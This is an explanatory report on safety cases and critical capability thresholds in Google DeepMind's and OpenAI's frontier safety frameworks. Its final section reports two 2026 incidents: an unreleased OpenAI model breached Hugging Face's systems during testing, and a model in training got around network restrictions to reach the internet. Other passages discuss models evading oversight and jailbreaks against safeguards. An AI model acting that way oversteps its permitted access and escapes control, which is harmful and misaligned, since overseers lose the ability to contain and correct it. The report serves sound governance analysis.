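# Safety cases at critical capability levels in frontier AI safety frameworks

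## What is a safety case, and where does it fit in an AI safety framework?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms and makers of military aircraft have written them for decades. Since 2024, researchers and companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. Google DeepMind now requires a safety case before it releases certain models.

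That requirement is part of a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules for finding and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework as a company's policy for all its frontier systems and a safety case as an assessment of one system. A safety case usually informs a single go/no-go decision, such as whether to release a model. The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and the decision-makers then read it.

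### Three definitions

Much of the AI literature takes its definition of a safety case from British defence procurement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes it from the 2007 issue of Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's safety requirements for the systems it buys. The standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The ministry's current guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), repeats this definition almost unchanged. It also distinguishes the safety case, which draws on all of a project's safety information, from the shorter report that summarises it.

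Buhl and colleagues cite the same standard but write "safe enough" where the ministry has "safe", meaning that the system poses no unacceptable risk. This is a more realistic target, since no useful system is free of risk. They divide a case into objectives (what must hold for the system to count as safe enough), arguments that the objectives hold, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which all of these are valid. They treat the system as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is not.

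Google's definition is the narrowest. The glossary of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a safety case as "an assessable argument" showing how the developer has reduced the severe risks tied to a model's critical capability levels (CCLs) to an acceptable level. CCL is Google DeepMind's term for a capability level at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) had already used the phrase "assessable argument" in February 2025.

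The defence definition covers a whole system, whereas Google's covers particular risks of that system, so a harm that belongs to no CCL falls outside the case. Google's one-sentence definition also omits evidence and operating environment, although the glossary then lists considerations an argument may rest on, including the scope of the deployment and how well the mitigations work. Google's "assessable" is also weaker than the defence definition's "compelling", because a reviewer can assess a bad argument. Google leaves it to the people who decide on the release to judge whether the argument succeeds.

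### Claim, argument and evidence

A hot-water tank in an office building shows how the parts of a safety case work together. The top-level claim, the single statement the case is meant to establish, is that the tank will not burst in normal use. The building's engineer has three pieces of evidence. The manufacturer pressurized the tank to 12 bar without damage. A technician tested the relief valve, and it opened at 6 bar. According to the data sheets, the heater puts in at most 20 kilowatts and the open valve can release 30.

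The argument connects these facts, none of which is about bursting, to the risk that the tank will burst. Pressure becomes dangerous if the thermostat sticks and the heater keeps running. The valve then opens at half the pressure the tank has already withstood and releases heat faster than the heater supplies it, so the pressure stays well below 12 bar. Without the data sheets, both test results would still be true, but the claim would no longer follow, because a valve can open on time and still release too little heat. The case also depends on the setting, so if the landlord installs a 40-kilowatt heater next year, it will no longer cover the tank.

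Feakins and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm (here, hot water under pressure). Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and inherent risk is the risk before anyone adds protection such as the valve. Engineers first try to remove the hazard, and where they cannot, they make the harm less likely or less severe. The risk that remains, such as the chance that the valve jams, is the residual risk. The British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" allows the person responsible to accept this residual risk once reducing it further would take effort grossly out of proportion to the gain.

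A safety case for a water tank can fit in a paragraph, but cases for aircraft or reactors can become very long, and engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) runs from a top-level goal through sub-goals to "solutions", which are references to data, while Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) uses the three parts in its name. Both notations let readers trace which evidence supports which claim and notice where a step is missing. Feakins and colleagues found such a gap in a published CAE template for AI, where the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

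### From British reactors to offshore oil

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces the concept to the Nuclear Installations Act of that year. Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. Barrell (1992), then head of the government's Offshore Safety Division, recalled that a 1974 explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough reshaped the British approach to major hazards on land. On 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people on an oil platform in the North Sea. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted by Thompson and Taylor (2018) in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations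 followed in 1992.

Cullen's recommendation moved the burden of proving safety to the operator, the company that knows the plant best. Under prescriptive rules, the regulator specifies the measure, such as a type of valve or a thickness of wall, and the operator complies. An operator could follow every rule and still run a dangerous platform if the rule-writers had not foreseen the danger. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to work out what could go wrong on its own installation and show that its controls are good enough.

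*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends the change, arguing that rulemaking could never have kept up with the technology and would have stifled innovation, including innovation in safety. Wilkinson thinks prescription alone "could not have done the job", and describes safety cases as an addition to the regulator's tools, not a replacement for all the others.

The same reasoning attracts people who work on AI governance. Nobody can list today the right safeguards for a model two generations ahead, and the developer will know more about that model than any official. But the reasoning assumes that the developer looks hard for problems and that a reviewer can catch the ones it missed. Experience in industry is only modestly reassuring on this point. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe that they do. Sujan and colleagues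 (2016) report a criticism, dating back to the inquiry into the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod, that poor safety cases contributed to accidents.

### The order of steps in a frontier safety framework

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counts twelve developers with published policies of this kind, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The companies use different terms, but their policies all name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them, and link the thresholds to mitigations. Google's framework describes these steps in enough detail to serve as the example, and weapons of mass destruction are the easiest of its risk areas to follow.

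1. The developer builds a threat model, an account of how a model could contribute to severe harm. Google looks for the main foreseeable paths. One of them is a small group that wants a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and lacks the expertise to make it.
2. It turns the threat model into a capability threshold. Google defines a CCL as the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need for the path to be open. For these weapons, the model must help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.
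3. It evaluates the model against the threshold. Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations, and gives the model extra tools and computing power where these matter to the threat, since users will do the same after release. An alert threshold, which Google sets somewhat below the CCL, warns that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The product of this step is an estimate of inherent risk.
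4. It applies mitigations. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need in order to run a copy. Deployment mitigations limit harm from the model's use, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or by monitoring accounts.
5. It estimates the residual risk. Google's staff attack their own safeguards to see how well they hold, then combine the results with judgements about how likely misuse is and how far the model's capabilities might still improve.
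6. Somebody decides. At Google an internal governance body determines whether the residual risk is acceptable.

The safety case comes between the fifth and sixth steps. Once a model has reached a CCL, Google supplements the residual risk assessment with a safety case, which the governance body considers when making its decision. The framework doesn't define "acceptable" numerically. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it weighs mitigations by their proportionality to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". This standard is looser than the British test of gross disproportion, under which anyone who wants to stop reducing a risk must show that reducing it further would be unreasonable.

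Google writes no safety case for a model below the CCL. If its evaluations show that a model has reached none of the thresholds, Google deems the risk acceptable because such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute much to the harms in question. Researchers call this an inability argument, and Buhl and colleagues treat it as the natural first safety case for a frontier model. They would also have the developer explain why a model that stays below the thresholds is safe enough to release. Google's approach leaves a gap because evaluators who wrongly conclude that a model is below the CCL never have to lay out their reasoning in a safety case.

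Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI come too late in development. In the older industries, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and stays in use until the operator scraps the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of choices engineers made throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. They find that the AI literature mostly argues from tests on a finished model. Google's framework partly meets the objection by providing for mitigations during training as well as after it, and for revisions to a safety case when new information emerges after release. But the framework makes the safety case a supplement to an assessment of safeguards, and doesn't require it to explain why the developer built the model as it did.

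### How a safety case differs from an evaluation result and a system card

An evaluation result is evidence, and it supports a claim of safety only when combined with an argument. If a model fails a set of virology tasks, for example, somebody still has to argue that these tasks are the ones that would hold an attacker back, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that better tools will not change the result within a few months.

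The safety case sketched in Buhl and colleagues' paper requires more than model evaluations. Its objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million, and no benchmark produces such a figure. The evaluation report is one of five bodies of evidence. The others are a report on how the developer identified the risks, a consultation with experts on where the capability limits should lie, the findings of outside testers who attacked the model, and a forecast of how far improvements after release could raise its capabilities. The case also includes a margin for one year of better prompting and tooling, and the developer must write a new case once progress has used up that margin. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that a case like it would be adequate even for near-term systems.

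Developers publish a system card (some companies call it a model card) alongside a model to describe its training, test results and safeguards. Much of this information can be used in a safety case. Feakins and colleagues observe that developers implicitly make a risk argument when they publish a card, for instance by presenting evidence that the model will not give out weapons-related content. Readers have to work out for themselves what level of risk the developer considers acceptable and why these particular tests show that the model meets it.

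In practice the two kinds of document overlap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October with the company's newest model, follows the order of the framework in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from threat modelling through the assessment against the CCL to a conclusion. It covers the robustness of the safeguards in a separate chapter, and its chapter on loss of control includes a section on key assumptions. A reviewer needs those assumptions to judge whether the conclusion follows, and a table of scores alone would not include them.

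## What does Google DeepMind require when a model reaches a critical capability level?

The current rules are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), released on 17 April 2026. This seems to be the latest version, since it is the most recent on Google DeepMind's own list and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported on 23 September that it was still the latest. In October Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon against tracked capability levels (TCLs), the lower thresholds introduced in version 3.1. Google has promised to review the framework at least once a year, so a successor could appear by April 2027.

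### Five critical levels and two tracked ones

Google sorts its thresholds into four risk domains, three of which concern misuse. The fourth covers both machine learning research and development (ML R&D), where a model speeds up work on stronger models, and misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions.

| Risk domain | Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security level for the weights |
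|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| CBRN | CBRN uplift TCL | Help the same actors enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | None stated |
| Cyber | Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
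| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| ML R&D and misalignment | Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Understand its own deployment and get around basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | None stated |
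| ML R&D and misalignment | ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Speed up AI development, with the result that progress has become substantially faster than historical rates | 3 |
| ML R&D and misalignment | ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | 4 |

"Uplift" is the extra help an attacker gets from the model, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. The security levels follow a scale by RAND, a research organisation, in which a higher number means protection against more capable thieves.

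Google puts no figure on "severe" or "significant", though some of its earlier thresholds were more exact. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) illustrated one research threshold with a threefold gain in the pace of algorithmic progress. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as its example, and defined Cyber uplift level 1 as cutting the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the company later rewrote its definitions to single out the threats that need the strictest governance. The new definitions omit the figures, so whether a model has reached a CCL, and therefore requires a safety case, now depends more on the assessors' judgement.

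The acceleration level also has a timing problem. In version 2.0, a model reached the equivalent level if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) dropped the word "can", and version 3.1 keeps the shorter wording. Under a literal reading, a model now reaches this CCL only after researchers have used it and AI development has sped up, even though Google wants a safety case before this kind of use. An alert threshold could close the gap if Google set it low enough and wrote the safety case as soon as a model crossed it, but the framework doesn't require Google to do this.

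### When Google tests a model, and what a warning leads to

Google DeepMind requires a critical capability assessment, which measures a model against the CCLs and TCLs, before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It treats later versions from the same foundational training run as the same model, and first checks whether they need a new assessment. After each round of post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a product, staff compare characteristics of the new version, such as its size and general benchmark scores, with those of the last version they assessed.

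Google repeats the full assessment only if the model's capabilities have risen materially and Google believes that the rise could undermine its reasons for having accepted the risk. Version 3.0 contained only the first condition. The second saves work when, for example, a model has become much better at translation but no better at chemistry. It also lets staff decide, before anyone has run the full tests, that the results wouldn't change the verdict, though they may run lighter, automated versions as a check. In version 1.0, Google had aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

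The assessment centers on the early warning evaluations. For the misuse levels, Google has to allow for outsiders who work harder than its own testers to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. For the ML R&D levels, it may also use records of how much its models have sped up its own work, because it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does.

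If a model crosses the alert threshold for a CCL, Google must analyse how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. Most plans will consist of mitigations, but if Google finds that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets Google respond to a warning by making future warnings less likely. Google defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, so it has no comparable warning for TCLs.

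Google's rules cover assessments that indicate a model has reached a threshold and those that indicate it has reached none. They don't cover inconclusive assessments, which can occur in practice. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's summary for that model "cannot rule out various thresholds".

### What triggers a safety case

The duties depend on which threshold the model has reached and on what Google wants to do with it.

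| Finding | Residual risk assessment | Safety case | What needs approval first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CCL or TCL reached | No | No | Nothing under these rules |
| Alert threshold for a CCL crossed | Not for this reason alone; Google draws up a response plan | No | Nothing for this reason alone |
| CBRN TCL reached | Yes | No | External deployment |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL reached | Yes, periodically | No | External deployment and high-risk internal deployment |
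| Misuse CCL reached (CBRN, cyber or manipulation) | Yes | Yes | External deployment |
| ML R&D CCL reached | Yes | Yes | External deployment and high-risk internal deployment |

Google DeepMind requires neither document for further development of a model, whichever critical capability level it has reached. Researchers can keep training a model at the automation level while colleagues are still assessing whether its safeguards are good enough.

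High-risk internal deployment means use by Google's own staff that could enable severe harm, such as automating AI research or building the company's security infrastructure. A model that helps people make weapons is dangerous mainly when outsiders use it, and Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own employees. A model that does AI research could cause harm even if it is used only inside the company. Flynn and colleagues explain that this is why Google extended its safety case reviews to internal use in version 3.0. That version covered "large scale internal deployments". Google has since replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", so the rule now depends on how dangerous Google judges a use to be rather than on how many employees are involved.

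Versions 2.0 and 3.0 described the ability in the stealth and situational awareness TCL in almost the same words, but as a CCL called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that developers should prepare a safety case for such models that would hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". Version 3.0 labelled the level illustrative and gave no rules for accepting its risk. Version 3.1 requires a risk assessment for this ability, but no safety case. Google can also accept the risk on the ground that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Version 3.1 drops a second instrumental reasoning level, for models that could undermine human control even under monitoring, and does not replace it.

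Google DeepMind may skip the critical capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as access for a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function finds that the residual risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a CCL or TCL. The footnote with this exception adds "including with a safety case where a CCL has been reached". Google therefore seems to still need a safety case, which could assume that the model has reached a CCL and show that a few trusted testers could do little harm with it. However, the wording leaves it unclear whether a safety case is required if nobody has tested the model.

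### A hypothetical model at Cyber uplift level 1

Suppose Google has trained a new model and wants to sell access to it. In the early warning evaluations, the model breaks into well-defended test networks and crosses the alert threshold, so the assessors must decide whether it has reached the CCL. Google DeepMind's approach, described in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, was to study several high-impact attacks, estimate with experts the resources each step had required, and consider how far AI could reduce them. Suppose finding an unknown flaw in widely used software took a skilled team four months, and the new model does it in a weekend. The assessors conclude that the model would make severe attacks more likely than in a world without generative AI, and that it has therefore reached Cyber uplift level 1.

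Under the response plan, engineers train the model to refuse requests for working attack code. They add a monitor that flags suspicious accounts and give fuller access only to security professionals who have proved their identity. Google's red team, the staff who attack its safeguards, finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) within two days. After the engineers fix the weakness, the red team takes three weeks to find another jailbreak.

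The residual risk assessment starts from these results. It may also cover how many attackers are likely to try, how much tools might improve the model after release, and what would happen if someone disabled the monitor. The safety case then has to connect all this to a top-level claim, for instance that public access through Google's own servers, with these safeguards, raises the likelihood of a severe cyberattack by no more than an acceptable amount. Other staff check whether the weights are protected to level 2+. The documents go to what Google DeepMind calls "the appropriate governance function", which decides whether to allow the release. Only external deployment has to wait for this decision, so if the weights are adequately protected, Google's employees can use the model in the meantime and its researchers can train it further.

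Suppose the governance function approves, and two months later Google's monitoring detects criminals sharing a new jailbreak. The company may revise its safeguards, its risk assessment and its safety case. If it changes the case materially, it has to submit the new version to the governance function. Google sets no deadline for this, and no rule requires it to withdraw the model during the review.

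If the model has instead reached only the CBRN TCL, the engineers still build safeguards, the red team still attacks them, and the governance function still has to find the residual risk acceptable before any external release. But nobody writes a safety case, so the governance function receives the test results and the estimates of likely misuse without a separate argument that together they make the release acceptable. There is also no recommended security level, so Google only has to judge that its protection of the weights is adequate.

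### What the argument can rest on

Google DeepMind's glossary lists considerations on which a safety case may rest. For misuse they are:

- how well the mitigations work
- the scope of the deployment, since a small private release carries less risk than a public one
- the capabilities and mitigations of other publicly available models
- how often related events have happened and how severe they were

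For ML R&D and misalignment, the safety case may rest on how well the mitigations work relative to the model's capabilities, on the model's propensities (what it tends to do), and on the severity of related events. These are only examples, so a case may omit any of them or use other considerations.

The comparison with other public models is the consideration most open to dispute. Suppose ten criminal groups could carry out a severe attack with help from a capable model, and a rival company has already made such a model public with few safeguards. All ten groups can use it. If Google releases an equally capable model with somewhat better safeguards, the number of groups able to attack is still ten. The release adds no risk, and withholding the model would have denied honest users its benefits without protecting anyone. This marginal reasoning, as economists would call it, is sound for a single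 decision.

This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. Suppose the ten groups can also get past Google's safeguards. The rival can then argue that withdrawing its own model would still leave ten groups able to attack, because they could use Google's. Each company can truthfully say that its model makes no difference, yet if both companies withdrew their models, none of the groups could attack. The least protected model on the market then sets the standard for all the others, and no developer's safety case accounts for the harm that the models make possible together.

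The framework offers some protection against this. In Google's example of such a comparison, the other company's model has less effective safeguards than the model under assessment, so a developer that followed the example would need better safeguards than those of the model it cited. But the summary of Google's acceptance rules omits this condition and mentions only other models that are "similarly capable and have few mitigations". The definition of the CCLs gives firmer protection. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a competitor's release can't keep a Google model below a CCL. Google still has to write the safety case, and its reviewers can see how much of the argument depends on competitors. They could also ask for an estimate of the risk without the comparison, though Google's rules don't require one.

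Google writes that its mitigations will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It treats this as a reason for flexibility, although the same point could also support common rules for developers. The clearest example is the security of model weights, where Google may lower its recommended level if equally capable public models have weaker security. Version 2.0 of the framework allowed this comparison only with models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, that condition no longer applies.

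### Security, risk limits and publication

A model that has reached a critical capability level (CCL) has to pass two separate tests. The first covers deployment mitigations and requires a safety case. The second covers the security of the model's weights and does not require one. Google DeepMind waives the deployment test for further development but not the security test, so only the security test applies while a model is still in training.

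Security level 2+ starts from RAND's second level and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. Google's examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access and a team that can respond to incidents at any hour. A model can pass the security test without having the recommended level of security. Google may find the existing security adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or may decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

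The separation matters because someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A safety case might show convincingly that nobody can prompt the model into helping with a cyberattack, but that conclusion would not cover a stolen copy that has been retrained. Reviewers therefore need to see the security judgement alongside the safety case.

Google allows a model to be deployed if the evidence suggests that the mitigations have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". Google sets no numerical limit, so two careful reviewers there could agree on all the evidence about a model and still disagree about whether to release it.

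The framework does not require Google to publish a safety case. Google DeepMind says only that it aims to share information with government authorities if it judges that a model at a critical capability level poses a material risk to the public that mitigations have not addressed. It lists evaluation results and mitigation plans as information it may share, but not the safety case. The condition also makes disclosure unlikely in ordinary circumstances, because if a model has a successful safety case, Google believes it has mitigated the model's risks.

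### How the wording changed across four versions

| Version | Safety-case wording | Deployments covered | What Google must find before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | "A robustness target is set based on a safety case" | Those at the third of four levels of deployment mitigation | That the safeguards meet the target |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "The assessment takes the form of a safety case" | General availability | That the safety case for each CCL is adequate |
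| 3.0 (September 2025) | "The assessment takes the form of a safety case" | External; for ML R&D CCLs also large-scale internal | That the safety case for each CCL is adequate |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | "the residual risk assessment will be supplemented with a safety case" | External; for ML R&D CCLs also high-risk internal | That the residual risk is acceptable, "including a safety case where a CCL has been reached" |

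In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind used the safety case to work out how strong the safeguards had to be, and a red team then had to show that they were strong enough. The aim was to keep the number of incidents "below a prespecified amount", which is the closest Google has come to a numerical limit. Google DeepMind had not yet decided which CCLs called for which level of mitigation, so reaching a CCL did not in itself trigger a safety case. Version 2.0 required a safety case before the general release of a model that had reached a CCL, and version 3.0 extended this requirement to all external deployments.

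Google's language about stopping work became softer over the same period. In version 1.0, Google wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or introduce additional protocols, if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the right mitigations were ready. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such sentence. They still forbid deployment without approval but don't mention pausing development.

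The phrase "supplemented with a safety case" in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework is weaker than the wording in version 3.0. Under version 3.0, the safety case was the assessment, and the model could not be released unless the governance function found it adequate. Under version 3.1, the governance function judges the residual risk, with the safety case as one input. It could find gaps in the safety case and still approve the release because of other evidence in the assessment. Version 3.1 also drops the phrase about each CCL, so a model that has reached both a cyber and a CBRN level might get one safety case instead of two.

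The change can be read more generously, since the case is still mandatory for a model at a CCL and Google now wants a residual risk assessment as well. The bracketed words in the approval rule could also mean that the case itself has to show that the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 requires risk assessments at the TCLs too, and frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, counts the TCLs among the version's improvements but calls its governance section thin. But Google could have kept the word "adequate" if it wanted the safety case to remain decisive. Its change log doesn't mention the new wording and records only "more detail on our risk management process", an entry that Rijo classes as editorial.

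## What do OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers require?

OpenAI asks for two reports, whereas Google asks for a safety case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Unlike Google, OpenAI quantifies severe harm, defining it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

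### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of capability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat.

| Capability | High | Critical | What OpenAI requires at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
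| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research | Security controls |

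OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological and chemical threats compared with the tools available in 2021, so a model can't stay below the thresholds for these threats just because a competitor recently released one that offers similar help. Google's rules don't allow this either.

OpenAI still uses a numerical threshold for self-improvement, of the kind that Google removed. A model is Critical if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Staff can confirm this only after it has happened, which is also a weakness of Google's acceleration level. OpenAI therefore adds a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, which staff could test for before the speed-up begins.

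OpenAI's rules for Critical models apply earlier than Google's rules for models at a CCL. Google asks for no safety case while a model is in development. OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, even if it never plans to release the model. It also requires any Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, although, read literally, the rule on halting requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards and controls before work resumes.

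### Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and add anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study by an outside organisation.

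OpenAI therefore writes a report even on a model that turns out to be below the High level, whereas Google writes a safety case only for a model at a CCL. However, a Capabilities Report mainly records evidence, and its writers don't have to argue that a model below the threshold is safe to release.

If a model reaches a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm and match each one to safeguards. They also describe how well the safeguards work, assess the residual risk and note any limitations. The SAG can recommend deployment, ask for further tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

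A Safeguards Report contains most of what a safety case needs. OpenAI suggests claims that the evidence could support, for example that malicious users can't get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. But OpenAI doesn't require an argument that connects these claims to a conclusion about the whole deployment. A report on a cyber model could list four routes to a severe attack and describe a well-tested safeguard for each, without explaining why there are no other routes. The writer of a safety case would have to argue that the list is complete, whereas OpenAI's rules leave it to the SAG to notice any missing routes.

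OpenAI can also reuse these reports. It applies the framework to deployments whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses, and it expects most deployments to need few new safeguards. Reuse saves work when little has changed, but staff might rely on an old report for a model that has since learned to evade the monitor described in it. OpenAI asks for new work if a change, such as publishing the model's weights, means the old report no longer reasonably applies.

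OpenAI's and Google's rules would treat the hypothetical cyber model from the previous section differently. If the model can automate the discovery and exploitation of serious software flaws, OpenAI would class it as High. Both companies would require safeguards against misuse before outsiders could use it. OpenAI would also require safeguards against misalignment before large numbers of its own staff could use it, whereas Google's employees could use it while they waited for a decision. If the model could exploit flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, OpenAI would class it as Critical and would have to stop developing it until the company had a standard for such models.

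### When a rival releases a high-risk model

OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

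These conditions are stricter than Google's rules on comparisons with other public models, and they partly solve the problem of two companies each citing the other's model. Two companies can't each be more protective than the other, so they couldn't both use the clause. Standards could still fall towards those of the least careful developer. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards withstand expert attackers for three weeks, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards last two days. OpenAI could switch to safeguards that last three days and still be the more protective company. It would have to judge that the weaker safeguards add no meaningful risk, which is easy to believe when attackers can already use the rival's model.

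The SAG also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't apply the clause's conditions to this judgement, so a rival's release could influence a decision without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

### Harm before release

Google's and OpenAI's frameworks both concentrate on the moment before deployment, but two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 showed that a model can cause problems before then. In July, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 20 September, a research model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most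 capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

OpenAI hadn't released either model when the incidents happened, so a safety case due just before release would have come too late. Google's current rules also wouldn't have required an earlier one.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned RL run. Before the July incident, it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and had left out some training runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring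 for all RL training and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

The same post announced that OpenAI would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover both training and deployment. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It had not yet made this revision on 7 August 2026, when it determined that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, so it had to handle Astra under the existing framework.

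OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new framework yet. Its *Safety* page includes no new version among the posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, and the company announced its later changes in separate posts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a different document, which explains how the company assesses risks under Californian and European law and mainly covers models already deployed externally.

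### OpenAI's guidelines for training

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability. OpenAI was still writing a framework to codify the practices, so the guidelines describe what it thinks a good case should include but don't bind it to produce one.

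They are also narrow in scope. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. They therefore leave out the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The technical guidelines deal with alignment training, containment and monitoring, each of which protects against failures of the others.

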